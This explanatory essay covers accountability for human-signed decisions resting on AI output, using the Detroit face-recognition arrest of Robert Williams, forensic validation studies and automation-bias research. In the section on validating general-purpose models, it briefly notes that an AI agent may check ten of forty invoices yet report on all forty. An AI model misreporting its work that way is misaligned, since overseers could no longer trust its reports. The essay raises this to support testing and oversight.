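# Accountability when a human signs a decision that rests on AI analysis

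## What a signature vouches for when the analysis came from AI

Officials, doctors, police officers, expert witnesses and managers increasingly sign decisions based on analysis by an AI system. The system matches a face, scores an application or summarises a file, and a person then puts their name to the arrest, the refusal or the diagnosis. Law and professional custom treat the person who signs as responsible for the decision. The problem of accountability arises because that person may not have judged the matter, or been in a position to judge it.

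### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home for a watch theft he had not committed. It was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest resulting from a false face recognition match, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation whose lawyers represented him. He sued, and the case settled before any court ruled on who was at fault. The account below therefore draws on his complaint, the city's reply and the detective's sworn testimony, which disagree in places.

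A security camera recorded the theft at one of the watchmaker Shinola's shops in October 2018. In March 2019 a detective sent a still from the footage to a police analyst, who forwarded it to the Michigan State Police for a face recognition search. Such software compares the face in the submitted picture with a database of photographs and returns the closest candidates. The state police sent back an "Investigative Lead Report" naming only Williams. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) adds that the match was to an expired driving licence photo, and that his newer licence photo, also on file, had not come up as a likely match.

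The City of Detroit's *Defendants' Answer to Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2023) admits that the report carried a warning in capitals that it was not a positive identification and did not amount to probable cause, the grounds that American law requires for an arrest. It also admits that the report gave neither a confidence score nor any other candidates, and that the department had not tried to obtain them. So Donald Bussa, the detective who took over the case, could not tell from the report whether Williams had come out far ahead of the next candidate or barely ahead, though he could have asked. He could also compare the two pictures by eye. In the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Det. Donald Bussa* (2024), he testified that he did this with every match he received and had never rejected one. He thought the still was sharp and well lit, and he did not think the thief's hat would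 affect the search. Williams's lawyers describe the same still as dim and low in resolution, with the face turned away and partly hidden, all of which make a false match more likely.

The next step was a photo line-up, in which a witness looks at six photographs, one of them of the suspect. A Shinola representative had told Bussa that the company did not want to force its employees to appear in court, and an attempt to hold a line-up with one of them failed. Bussa then turned to a loss-prevention contractor who had watched the theft on video, and she picked Williams. He testified that a prosecutor had approved using her as the witness beforehand.

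What could she vouch for? Only that one of six faces resembled the man in the footage. The software had already answered much the same question from the same footage. A face search exists to find people who look like the picture, so a person who then compares that picture with the best lookalike in a large database has a good chance of agreeing, whether or not it is the right man. On paper there were now two pieces of evidence, but they shared a source and could share its error. (Williams's lawyers also allege that she knew about the match beforehand and had a still from the video in front of her while she chose. The city denied it.)

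Bussa wrote the request for an arrest warrant the same day. Williams's lawyers treat this document as the detective's affidavit, the sworn statement on which a magistrate relies, though the city disputed their account of it. The request reported that face recognition had come back with "a hit". Bussa agreed under questioning that it contained nothing about the quality of the image or the reliability of the technology or of this match. It stated that the contractor had reviewed video, but did not explicitly say that she had seen nothing else. Of everyone who approved the warrant, Bussa was the best placed to check, because he had the footage and the warning and knew who the witness was. But he could not check the search itself, and he testified that he did not know what the software compared a face against.

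The people who approved Bussa's request had less to go on than he did. Bussa thought the supervisor was responsible for making sure his paperwork met the department's standards. His own supervisors had left for the day, so he took the request to the only sergeant in the building, who had never heard of the case. According to the complaint, this sergeant worked in timekeeping and had no experience of investigations. He could check whether the papers were complete and consistent, but not much more.

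A prosecutor approved the request on 24 August 2019, and a magistrate issued the warrant soon after. Bussa testified that he sent the video with the papers and believed the prosecutor received it. The complaint alleges that neither the prosecutor nor the magistrate did. Without the video, a magistrate can decide only whether the facts in the papers, if true, justify an arrest. The papers reported a hit and an identification, and the magistrate may well have decided that question correctly.

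According to the testimony, some time before the line-up Bussa's captain asked why the request was not in yet and told him to submit it on the face match, since the prosecutor would "kick it back" if it was too weak. To his credit, Bussa held out for the line-up. But everyone in an approval chain can reason as the captain did. The detective can count on the sergeant, the sergeant on the prosecutor, and the prosecutor on the magistrate, who in turn assumes that the detective investigated.

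Williams spent about thirty hours in custody. By his account, two officers showed him the still, he held it up beside his face, and they realised he was not the man. They then told him they had no authority to release him. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

*Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reports that the city agreed to pay him $300,000. The settlement, which the parties filed with the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), contains no admission of liability, but it requires two examiners and a supervisor to sign each face recognition lead. The lead report must accompany any request for a warrant, and the report or its companion form must list whatever in the image makes the result less reliable. Police may no longer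 seek a warrant based only on a lead and a line-up; they need further, independent evidence. That rule probably prevents more mistakes than the extra signatures, because three people who study the same poor picture can all make the same mistake. The city also agreed to audit its arrests and warrants from face recognition leads back to February 2017, and the judge kept the power to enforce the agreement for four years.

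### Truth, judgement and answerability

The detective, the sergeant, the prosecutor and the magistrate were all signatories. A *signatory* is the person who formally makes or certifies a decision, report or opinion and answers for it by name. The face match and the contractor's choice were *intermediate findings*, meaning conclusions that a later decision rests on. Scores, summaries and recommendations can also be intermediate findings. They are easy to overlook because nobody signs them separately from the final document, such as the warrant.

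*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Relying on a machine is not enough to show the bias, because a person may have looked into the matter and found the machine right. Bussa's testimony contains evidence for and against the bias. He agreed that he used matches automatically, but he refused to request a warrant on a match alone. One man's recollection three years later is not enough to establish whether he showed the bias, and researchers have had to measure the tendency in experiments.

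A signature on a decision of this kind may vouch that the finding is true, that the signatory judged it, or that the signatory will answer for it. Readers of a signed document tend to assume all of this at once. Some invented cases show how easily it comes apart:

- A benefits officer approves two hundred computer-calculated payments before lunch without opening one. The software got every payment right, and the agency keeps no log of who approved what. The findings are true. Nobody judged them, and nobody could be made to answer for them.
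- A trainee radiologist studies a scan for ten minutes, weighs the AI system's mark against the patient's history, and wrongly concludes that the shadow is harmless. The report goes out under a consultant's name. The trainee judged the finding, but it is false and someone else will answer for it.
- The head of an agency resigns over a disastrous assessment that she had never seen. She has answered for it about as fully as anyone can, without having judged it.

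The Detroit case was less clear-cut than any of these. The magistrate may well have exercised judgement, but the papers left out important information. Williams sued the detective, the police chief and the city, and the city paid. The arrest had also needed approval from the sergeant, the prosecutor and the magistrate, but none of them was a defendant.

The distinction matters in practice because each claim requires different evidence. To test whether a finding is true, an auditor checks it against the facts. To test whether the signatory judged it, the auditor needs to know what the signatory looked at, for how long, and what would have changed their mind. To test whether the signatory is answerable for it, the auditor needs to know what happens to them after a mistake. A form that records only a name and a date provides almost none of this evidence.

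### What the human is there to do

Lawmakers who worry about an algorithm often require a person somewhere in the process. They add a human to do what the machine does badly and assume that the pair will have the strengths of both. In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". But a human and a machine together have problems that neither has alone, and the professors argue that the law should regulate the combined system. They take no side on whether people or algorithms decide better, and say they disagree among themselves about it.

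Their more useful contribution for present purposes is a list of nine roles that a human in such a process might play. Four bear directly on signatures. The human may be there to correct, which covers plain errors, bias, and cases whose circumstances the system does not fit. The human may be there to justify the decision by giving reasons for it. There is a dignitary role, which rests on the thought that a person facing a serious decision deserves to have another person consider them. And there is an accountability role: somebody has to bear the responsibility. (Among the others are slowing the process down and keeping it resilient when something fails.)

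An arrangement that suits one role can be useless for another. To correct errors, a reviewer needs evidence that the machine did not supply, time to weigh it, and the power to refuse. Giving reasons takes much less, and a reviewer whose job is to write reasons will look for whatever supports the finding. Bussa had reasons that would have persuaded many readers. A second radiologist who reads scans without knowing the first result may be very good at catching mistakes, but the patient never meets her and may feel no better treated. A hearing officer can listen patiently to a claimant for an hour and still have no way to test the score in the file. Bearing responsibility usually calls for seniority, and senior people are furthest from the evidence. The head of a large agency can answer for ten thousand decisions a year because nobody expects her to have read them.

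The sergeant's signature gave the department a name for the approval, so it may have served accountability to some degree, but it was nearly worthless as a way of catching errors. The two officers in the interview room, by contrast, caught the error as soon as they compared the photograph with the man, but by his account they lacked the power to act on it. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026), a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, starts from a parliamentary committee's view that a reviewer must be informed and independent. Crick adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on their judgement in the time available.

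### Reliance that institutions can answer for

People can reasonably sign decisions that rest on work they have not done themselves, and most hospitals could not function otherwise. A doctor who prescribes based on a blood test has not run the test, could not repair the analyser, and may have only a hazy idea of the chemistry. She is not at fault for relying on the result, and she would be a worse doctor if she insisted on redoing the laboratory's work.

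A doctor can rely on a laboratory result safely enough because other people do the checks she cannot. Laboratory staff run control samples with known values through the machine. Outside bodies send the laboratory test specimens and compare its answers with those of other laboratories. Somebody at the laboratory answers for its results. By signing, the doctor vouches for her use of the result, which includes checking whether it fits the patient. If a healthy-looking patient's potassium comes back dangerously high, she will suspect that blood cells burst in the sample, a familiar cause of false readings, and order a repeat.

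Little of this was in place in Detroit. Bussa testified that before July 2019 he knew of no policy or practice on how to use a search result, and that he had received no training in face recognition. The department relied on the search without knowing how strong the match was, and no one in the chain was assigned to find out. The failure was that each person relied on a check somebody else was supposed to have made, not that they relied on software.

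The comparison with a laboratory is imperfect, because AI output can settle more of a decision than a lab result does. A potassium level is a narrow fact, and the doctor still has to make a diagnosis. The face match addressed the only question in doubt, since the video already showed a theft and only the thief's identity was unknown. An AI system that recommends refusing a claim, or drafts an expert's entire opinion, covers even more of the decision. The more an intermediate finding settles, the less the signatory has left to judge and the more the signature depends on checks made elsewhere.

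An institution that uses AI findings, or an auditor or lawyer who examines them afterwards, needs to ask whether the finding is reliable, whether the human who signed judged it, and whether the person affected can contest it. A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another, because even a reliable system will be wrong about somebody, and a careful signatory may not have access to the fact that would reveal the mistake.

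Often the person affected does have that fact. But, as Crick points out, people may not know that AI influenced a decision about them, and a general description of how a system works may tell them little about their own case. According to the ACLU's complaint, the officers who arrested Williams would not explain why. He learned the charge by demanding to see the warrant, and he saw the face recognition report only when the officers questioning him the next day turned it over on the table. Nobody had asked him where he was at the time of the theft. His lawyers say he had been at work outside Detroit that day and was driving home when it happened.

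## Checking that an AI finding is reliable enough to use

The Detroit detective's warrant request included no figure for how often a face search picks out the wrong person. Forensic science also lacked such figures for much of its history. Trained, experienced examiners compared fingerprints, hairs, bullets and bite marks and testified under oath that two samples matched, but for most of these methods nobody had properly measured how often examiners were wrong.

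### Experts who vouched for untested methods

Fingerprint examiners long called their method infallible. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report to President Obama by his council of science advisers, describes how a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases. The official based this on the one mistake the bureau knew of among 11 million identifications in eleven years, and assumed that every mistake had come to light. In 2004 an FBI examiner wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Oregon. The examiner had reinterpreted five of the seven features first marked on the print to better fit Mayfield's.

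The FBI ran DNA tests on hairs that its laboratory had found indistinguishable under the microscope, and in 9 of 80 cases the hairs came from different people. A later review by the FBI and the Justice Department found that FBI hair examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in more than 95% of the cases in which they testified against a defendant at trial.

By then Congress had commissioned a wider review, mainly because many people had analysed what DNA work needed but hardly anyone had done so for other forensic fields. In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* concluded that much forensic evidence reached criminal trials "without any meaningful scientific validation". Its committee criticised the lack of studies of error in fingerprint work and noted a continuing dispute over whether bite-mark comparison was valid. It asked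 Congress to create an independent national institute of forensic science, but the government instead set up a national commission and a network of standards committees.

PCAST divides the proof a method needs into two parts. *Foundational validity* means that tests have shown the method to be repeatable (the same examiner gets the same answer each time), reproducible (other examiners get it too) and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. *Validity as applied* means that the examiner is capable of using the method, used it properly in this case, and claims no more for the result than the tests support. The material in the case must also resemble the material used in the tests. A face search could have an excellent record on passport photographs but lack validity as applied when a detective submits a dim still of a man in a hat.

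PCAST found fingerprint comparison foundationally valid, with a false match rate that could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. Mock jurors had guessed 1 in 5.5 million. Bite-mark analysis fell far short of foundational validity. In a 2010 experiment, researchers used a machine to bite live pigs, then asked examiners to choose among three sets of teeth or reject them all. When none of the three sets had made the bite, board-certified examiners still chose one 17% of the time. Examiners also disagreed about which injuries were bites. Shown the same photograph, one was certain that teeth had made the mark and another doubted it, and both cited their experience.

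DNA came out well for samples from one person or a simple mixture of two. For complex mixtures, PCAST rejected methods that rely on the examiner's judgement. It accepted some computer programs, but only within the range where studies had tested them: at most three contributors, with the smallest supplying at least 20% of the DNA. For such software it wanted answers to two questions, whether the method is sound and whether the code carries it out correctly. (Defendants have fought over access to that code, as a later section describes.)

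It recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, evaluate forensic methods every year, because NIST has no stake in convictions. It also recommended creating large public test collections and having experts tell juries the measured error rate.

### The objections

The National District Attorneys Association (2016), speaking for 2,500 district attorneys, wrote to the president that it had "substantial concern" about the report's logic. The FBI (2016) agreed that forensic science needs to meet high standards. In January 2017, PCAST (2017) issued an addendum in response to comments from all sides.

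Some practitioners feared that without bite-mark evidence, guilty people would go free. PCAST answered that the remedy for lacking a valid method is to develop one, and that it saw little hope of doing so for bite marks. The forensic scientist Christophe Champod complained that too much study of examiners' biases would draw effort away from building objective methods. Other researchers replied that hardly anyone was funding the study of bias.

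The hardest disagreement was over whether long practice, certification and the agreement of colleagues could stand in for tests. PCAST said that nothing can substitute for tests, and the evidence on fingerprints mostly supports this. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) tested working examiners and found no significant correlation between years on the job and accuracy. Certified examiners reached more conclusions than others but were not significantly more accurate. Of the participants, 65% said they knew of no case since their training in which they had wrongly ruled out a match, but 85% did so at least once during the test.

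PCAST probably went too far when it wrote that similarity between two samples has no value as evidence without a measured error rate. A match by an untested method may well mean something, but nobody knows how much, and a jury will guess. A judge in an early DNA case compared it to being told that two pictures match without being told whether both show two eyes or both show the *Mona Lisa*.

### How a black-box study works

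When a method depends on judgement, researchers cannot test each step separately. They give examiners problems with known answers and count the mistakes, without asking how anyone reached a conclusion. The examiner is the black box. Ulery and colleagues, from the FBI and the nonprofit Noblis, ran the first large study of this kind on fingerprints:

1. They collected 356 latent prints, the partial and often smudged marks that fingers leave on objects, and 484 reference prints taken under controlled conditions. They knew which finger had made each one.
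2. They built 744 pairs, 520 from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To find difficult different-finger pairs, they searched an FBI database of 58 million people for close lookalikes, since a real search turns up lookalikes too.
3. They recruited 169 practising examiners and assigned each about 100 pairs at random. The software showed the latent print first, and the examiner had to decide whether it was usable before seeing the other.
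4. For each usable print the examiner answered identification, exclusion or inconclusive, and could not go back to change it.
5. The researchers compared the answers with the truth. An identification of two different fingers is a false positive, and an exclusion of two prints from the same finger is a false negative.

The examiners made 6 false positives in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or 0.1%. The false negative rate was 7.5%. No two examiners made the same false positive, so a second examiner who did not know the first examiner's answer would probably have caught all six.

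The Justice Department proposed to PCAST that error rates could be multiplied when a second examiner checks the first. If one examiner errs once in 24 cases, two would agree on the error once in 576. This works only if their mistakes are unrelated, and two people are likely to make mistakes on the same poor-quality print. Multiplication predicts that two examiners will both wrongly exclude a pair of prints from the same finger 0.3% of the time, but the researchers estimated 0.85% from the actual answers in the 2011 data, nearly three times as often.

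Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, with 156 examiners, 300 pairs of prints and the FBI's newer and larger search system, which finds closer lookalikes. To and Cuellar (2026) report in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that each examiner was assigned 20 same-finger pairs and 80 different-finger pairs without knowing the proportions, and that the study gathered 14,224 responses. Examiners wrongly judged 0.2% of the different-finger pairs to be from the same finger and 4.2% of the same-finger pairs to be from different fingers.

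When both rates count every pair shown, false negatives fell from 5.3% in 2011 to 4.2% in the newer study. The 7.5% figure for 2011 leaves out pairs whose latent print the examiner rejected as unusable, so comparing it with 4.2% makes the improvement look much larger than it was. False positives went from about 0.1% to 0.2% when counted the same way, but one participant made most of them in the newer study, and Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence of a real increase.

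Such numbers may not apply to a whole profession. Most of the 2011 participants were volunteers, they knew it was a test, and the FBI was examining its own discipline. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) criticises researchers who turn such results into a profession-wide error rate. In a separate study by the Miami-Dade police, examiners made 42 false positives in 995 conclusive comparisons, more than 4%. The Miami researchers thought that 35 of these were clerical slips. PCAST rightly refused to exclude them after the fact, since a clerical slip in a real case can also send someone to jail. The Justice Department argued that the FBI's own checks would have exposed a rate that high. PCAST replied that someone independent should examine those checks, and that errors might even be more common in real casework, because examiners there know things about the suspect.

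### What to do with "inconclusive"

An examiner who answers "inconclusive" to everything never makes a mistake. The 2011 study counted such answers in the total but never as errors. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, recalculated its rates under other conventions:

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | False positive rate | False negative rate |
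|---|---|---|
| Counted in the total, never as errors | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Left out altogether | 0.2% | 14.2% |
| Counted as errors | 21% | 55% |

Some prints are too poor to judge, so an inconclusive answer is not always a mistake. PCAST preferred to leave inconclusive answers out when calculating error rates, because a defendant usually faces a definite conclusion. It gave the example of a method that yields 990 inconclusive results, 10 false positives and no correct answers in 1,000 tests. The method's false positive rate is 1% if all tests are counted and 100% if only the conclusive ones are. But leaving out inconclusive answers can also produce odd results. In a study of bullets, Luby and Kadane separated out the examiners who never ruled out a gun on the basis of its individual marks, which is policy in some laboratories. By PCAST's method, these examiners have a false positive rate of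 100% because they never answered "different gun".

*The Neglected Error* (2024) points out that an examiner can also abuse "inconclusive" by writing it where "exclusion" was the honest answer, which can make the false negative rate look lower than it is.

Luby and Kadane propose looking at which examiners give inconclusive answers, and on which items. Suppose a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. If two of eight examiners answered "inconclusive" on every item and the others never did, the examiners are the cause. If all eight answered "inconclusive" on the same item out of four, that item is too hard. Real data fall between these cases, so Luby and Kadane split the variation between examiners and items, and treat the examiners' share as potential error.

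In *Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates in Forensic Science*, the NIST scientists Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) recommend asking whether the analyst followed the method and how well the method separates matching from non-matching samples. In Forensic Magazine's *How to Handle Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates*, Lund says that a single error rate is suitable only if all cases are about equally hard and the expert must answer yes or no. NIST reports that the Texas Forensic Science Commission supports the advice, which includes stating how well the method performs on samples like those in the case. AI tools raise the same issue when they decline to answer or return a score in the middle of the range, and a buyer should ask the vendor how it counted those results.

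### Two calculations

Suppose a vendor tests a matching tool on 300 pairs of different faces and it makes no false matches. Its true error rate could still be about 1%. If the tool errs with probability p on each pair, the chance that it makes no errors on all 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p = 1%. By convention, statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound, since a higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time.

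If a test produces no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. PCAST gives a bound of 3% for 100 trials and 26% for 10 trials, where the approximation is rougher. Supporting a claimed error rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without an error. This assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real cases. For example, a test on 300 pairs of well-lit portraits doesn't establish how high the error rate could be on security footage.

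The next calculation shows how a rate that sounds tiny can still fill a list with the wrong people. Take a face recognition system that wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons, and run one picture against 10 million faces:

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

On average, then, the search will wrongly match about a hundred people to the picture. If the right person is in the database and the system never misses, he is one of about 101 matches, but if he isn't in the database, every match is wrong. Many systems show only the top few candidates, which makes the search look more selective than it was.

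PCAST's appendix reaches the same answer using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. In this example, a true match is 100,000 times as likely to trigger the system as a false one, and the starting odds against any one person in the database were 10 million to 1. The probability that a given match is right is therefore 100,000 / (100,000 + 10 million), or about 1%. Other evidence, such as a phone record that puts one of the hundred in the shop, can change the starting odds a great deal.

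A false positive rate is the share of different-finger comparisons that examiners wrongly declare to be matches. The National Institute of Justice funds research in this field, yet its *History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* explains the 0.1% false positive rate as meaning that examiners who declared a match were wrong once in 1,000 times. How often a declared match is wrong also depends on how many of the pairs really match. At the rates from the 2025 study, if only one pair in a hundred came from the same finger, 10,000 pairs would yield about 63 correct identifications and 20 false ones, so nearly a quarter of the declared matches would be wrong.

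A buyer also needs to know whether an error rate is per comparison or per search. Biometric Update's *ELFT shows improvements in latent fingerprint biometrics accuracy* reports that one program in NIST's tests of automated fingerprint search missed the right finger in about 2% of searches. At the same setting, it returned a false candidate in 1% of searches for a finger not on file. For a face search of 10 million people to return false candidates that rarely, its false match rate per comparison would have to be around one in a billion.

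### What regulators now ask of experts who use AI

Gary Pugh, then the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales, asked in *Using AI in forensic science* (2024) whether AI in the field can be validated, whether practitioners are in control of it, and whether expert opinion might become "entirely a product of AI".

The Forensic Science Regulator sets binding quality standards through a statutory code. The second version, *Forensic science activities* (2025), replaced the first in October 2025, according to Digital Forensics Magazine's *Forensic Science Regulator Statutory Code of Practice, Version 2 (May 2025)* (2025). Experts have to declare whether their work complies. The Forensic Capability Network's *Declaration Guidance Version 3* (2026) explains that the declaration must reflect the combined status of all the activities in the report. This is useful where a signed opinion rests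 on several intermediate findings, because the declaration must reflect a non-compliant first step even if the last step complied.

A declaration of non-compliance does not rule the evidence out. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator's Code* tells prosecutors to decide case by case, and to look more closely at new or rarely used methods, which presumably include most AI tools. The Academy of Experts, a professional body, published guidance on AI in February 2026 for expert witnesses in all kinds of cases. *New Guidance for Expert Witnesses on AI* (2026), a note on that guidance by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, lists invented content, bias and the difficulty of validation among the risks.

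None of this spares an institution the work of testing the particular tool it means to use.

### Validating a general-purpose model

A face search does one job, but a general-purpose model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, does whatever its user asks, so its method is harder to define. PCAST called a method objective if its steps are defined closely enough for a machine, or a person using little judgement, to carry them out, which allows each step to be tested. A large AI model runs on a machine, but nobody has written down the steps by which it decides that a medical file supports a claim, so testers have to treat it as a black box, as they do a fingerprint examiner.

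So the institution has to define the task first. Say a benefits agency wants a model to read medical files and report whether any doctor has recorded that the claimant cannot stand for an hour. The agency picks old files as messy as its real ones, including bad scans and handwritten notes, and two clinicians establish the right answers without using the model. The agency also decides in advance what error rate it will accept. Someone with no stake in the purchase runs the test and keeps the results for others to inspect. These steps closely follow PCAST's criteria for validation studies. PCAST also wanted separate groups to repeat the studies, which agencies with the same task could do for one another.

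The agency needs about 300 files that contain such a record, to test how often the model misses it, and 300 that do not, to test how often the model reports one that isn't there. If the model misses none of the first 300, its miss rate could still be 1%. In an office that handles 20,000 files containing such a record each year, the model would then overlook evidence for 200 people a year.

The result holds only for the version of the model, the instructions, the settings and the kind of file that the agency tested. Vendors replace models every few months, and a new version may do better on average while failing on files that the old one handled well. The agency should therefore keep using the tested version or repeat the test. Repeating it takes little time, since a model can read 600 files in an afternoon, whereas the fingerprint examiners had several weeks to get through 100 pairs each.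 Most of the work is in establishing the right answers, which the agency can sometimes reuse. Once staff have rewritten the instructions to fix the files that the model got wrong, success on those files proves little, and the agency needs fresh ones. It also needs fresh ones if the files and answers have been published, since a later model may have learned them in training.

Open-ended use is the bigger problem. A model's good record at finding a doctor's note is no evidence that it can weigh the opinions of two doctors who disagree, let alone recommend whether to pay. Each task has to be tested separately, and there may be no agreed right answer to test the recommendation against. An official who types a new question into a validated tool is using an unvalidated method, usually without realizing it.

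Copies of a model also tend to share their mistakes. Blind verification works for fingerprints because different examiners make mistakes on different prints, although even their errors overlapped more than they would have if they were independent. If the agency uses one copy of a model to check another, it should assume much more overlap until it has measured it.

AI agents, which carry out a chain of steps on their own, can make a kind of error that the fingerprint studies did not have to consider. An agent told to check forty invoices may check ten and report on all forty. In a validation test, the tester therefore has to use logs and the files the agent opened to score what it did, because the agent's own account is one of the things being tested.

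### Findings that can be checked directly

People can check some AI findings directly, however often the model has been wrong before. If a model claims that two numbers multiply to give a third, anyone with a calculator can check. When a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a separate program can confirm that every step follows from the ones before, even if nobody understands how the model found the proof. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, but that is usually much less work than checking the proof by hand.

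Little office work can be checked conclusively, though parts of it come close. A lawyer can look up a case that the model cites, and an auditor can redo a sum. Institutions can also make checking easier, for instance by requiring the model to give the page and line for every statement in a summary. The signatory can then check those statements against the source and vouch for them, whatever the model's error rate.

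The person who signs cannot directly confirm a face match or a prediction that a claimant will reoffend. They can inspect the two pictures or the list of risk factors, but that inspection is another fallible judgement with its own error rate. For findings like these, they have to rely mostly on how the system has performed in tests. Summaries can be checked directly only in part. Page references let a reader check everything a summary includes, but finding what it left out requires reading the whole file. Without doing that, the reader has to rely on tests of how often the model leaves out something that matters.

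## How people review findings that a machine has already made

A signatory's review of an AI finding has its own error rate. Researchers measure it much as they measure a fingerprint examiner's, except that they also show people a machine's answer and observe how they respond when it is wrong. The two useful measures are how often people accept the machine's answer when it is right and how often they reject it when it is wrong. Average accuracy doesn't separate these, so a reviewer who accepts every answer scores well whenever the machine does.

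Accepting a machine's wrong answers is the usual sign of automation bias. People also reject its right answers, which researchers call under-reliance, and doing so can cause just as much damage.

### Cockpits and candidate lists

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces research on automation bias to aviation. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two co-workers had students carry out a simulated flight task. Some students had only the gauges to watch, while others also had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that announced events needing a response. The students with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that the gauges showed but the aid failed to announce. They also followed the aid's instructions when these contradicted both their training and the gauges, which were always correct.

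Researchers still divide these mistakes into commission and omission errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines a commission error as following wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and an omission error as failing to act because the system gave no prompt. A benefits officer makes a commission error if she approves a payment the AI miscalculated when she has the payslips in front of her. Refusing a claim because the AI summary left out a doctor's letter is an omission error, which is much harder for her to notice because there is nothing on the screen to disagree with.

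Fingerprint examiners have much more at stake than students in a simulator. They work from ranked lists of candidate prints returned by an automated search, usually with the most likely match at the top. In a study reported in 2012, the psychologist Itiel Dror and his co-workers inserted 3,680 such lists, each with 15 candidates, into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the matching print. Some lists had it at the top, some had it further down, and some had no match.

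The position of the matching print affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called it inconclusive. False identifications were more likely near the top of the list, and examiners made them even when the right print was waiting further down. The software had not told anyone that the top candidate was the match. Its ranking was enough to sway people whose whole job is to compare prints for themselves. (The Detroit detective received a list with one name on it.)

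### Doctors who get wrong advice

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating beside each image. They believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

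| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced readers misread more than half of the images.

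Radiologists in both columns saw a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. The error rate was also artificial. A clinic would soon stop using a product that was wrong on 12 images in 40, and the study cannot show how radiologists would treat one that is wrong once in 500.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support helped them a great deal, but incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than they were with no support.

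Newer trials of language models, the AI systems that write text, find the same problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, is informative because all 44 participating physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

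The physicians with sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That average includes the three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so the difference on the other three was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed set was worse than no AI. It also can't show that the training was useless, since all the physicians had received it.

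Almost all of this evidence comes from written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that few randomised studies have tested AI advice during a live conversation with a patient, when a doctor is still gathering facts.

### What explanations do to the reviewer

A field experiment with 228 evaluators suggests that reviewers do not catch more of an AI system's mistakes when they can read its reasons. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which took place while MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose, screened entries for a global health challenge. Seventy-two experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 entries should advance. Depending on the condition, they worked without AI, saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or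 saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers did not plant errors, so the mistakes in the recommendations were GPT-4's own.

Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry when they received AI advice, whether or not it included a rationale. A rationale did not change how often they followed GPT-4's recommendations to reject on factual criteria, but on matters of opinion they followed such recommendations 12 percentage points more often when GPT-4 gave reasons. Experts were as susceptible to the AI's influence as non-experts.

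A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and adds a measure of quality. Both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, but adding rationales increased compliance without further improving quality. The researchers revised the paper again in 2026, and Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. Evaluators who read rationales were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, so they rejected more entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance. The panel's view is also an opinion, so these rejections were not necessarily mistakes.

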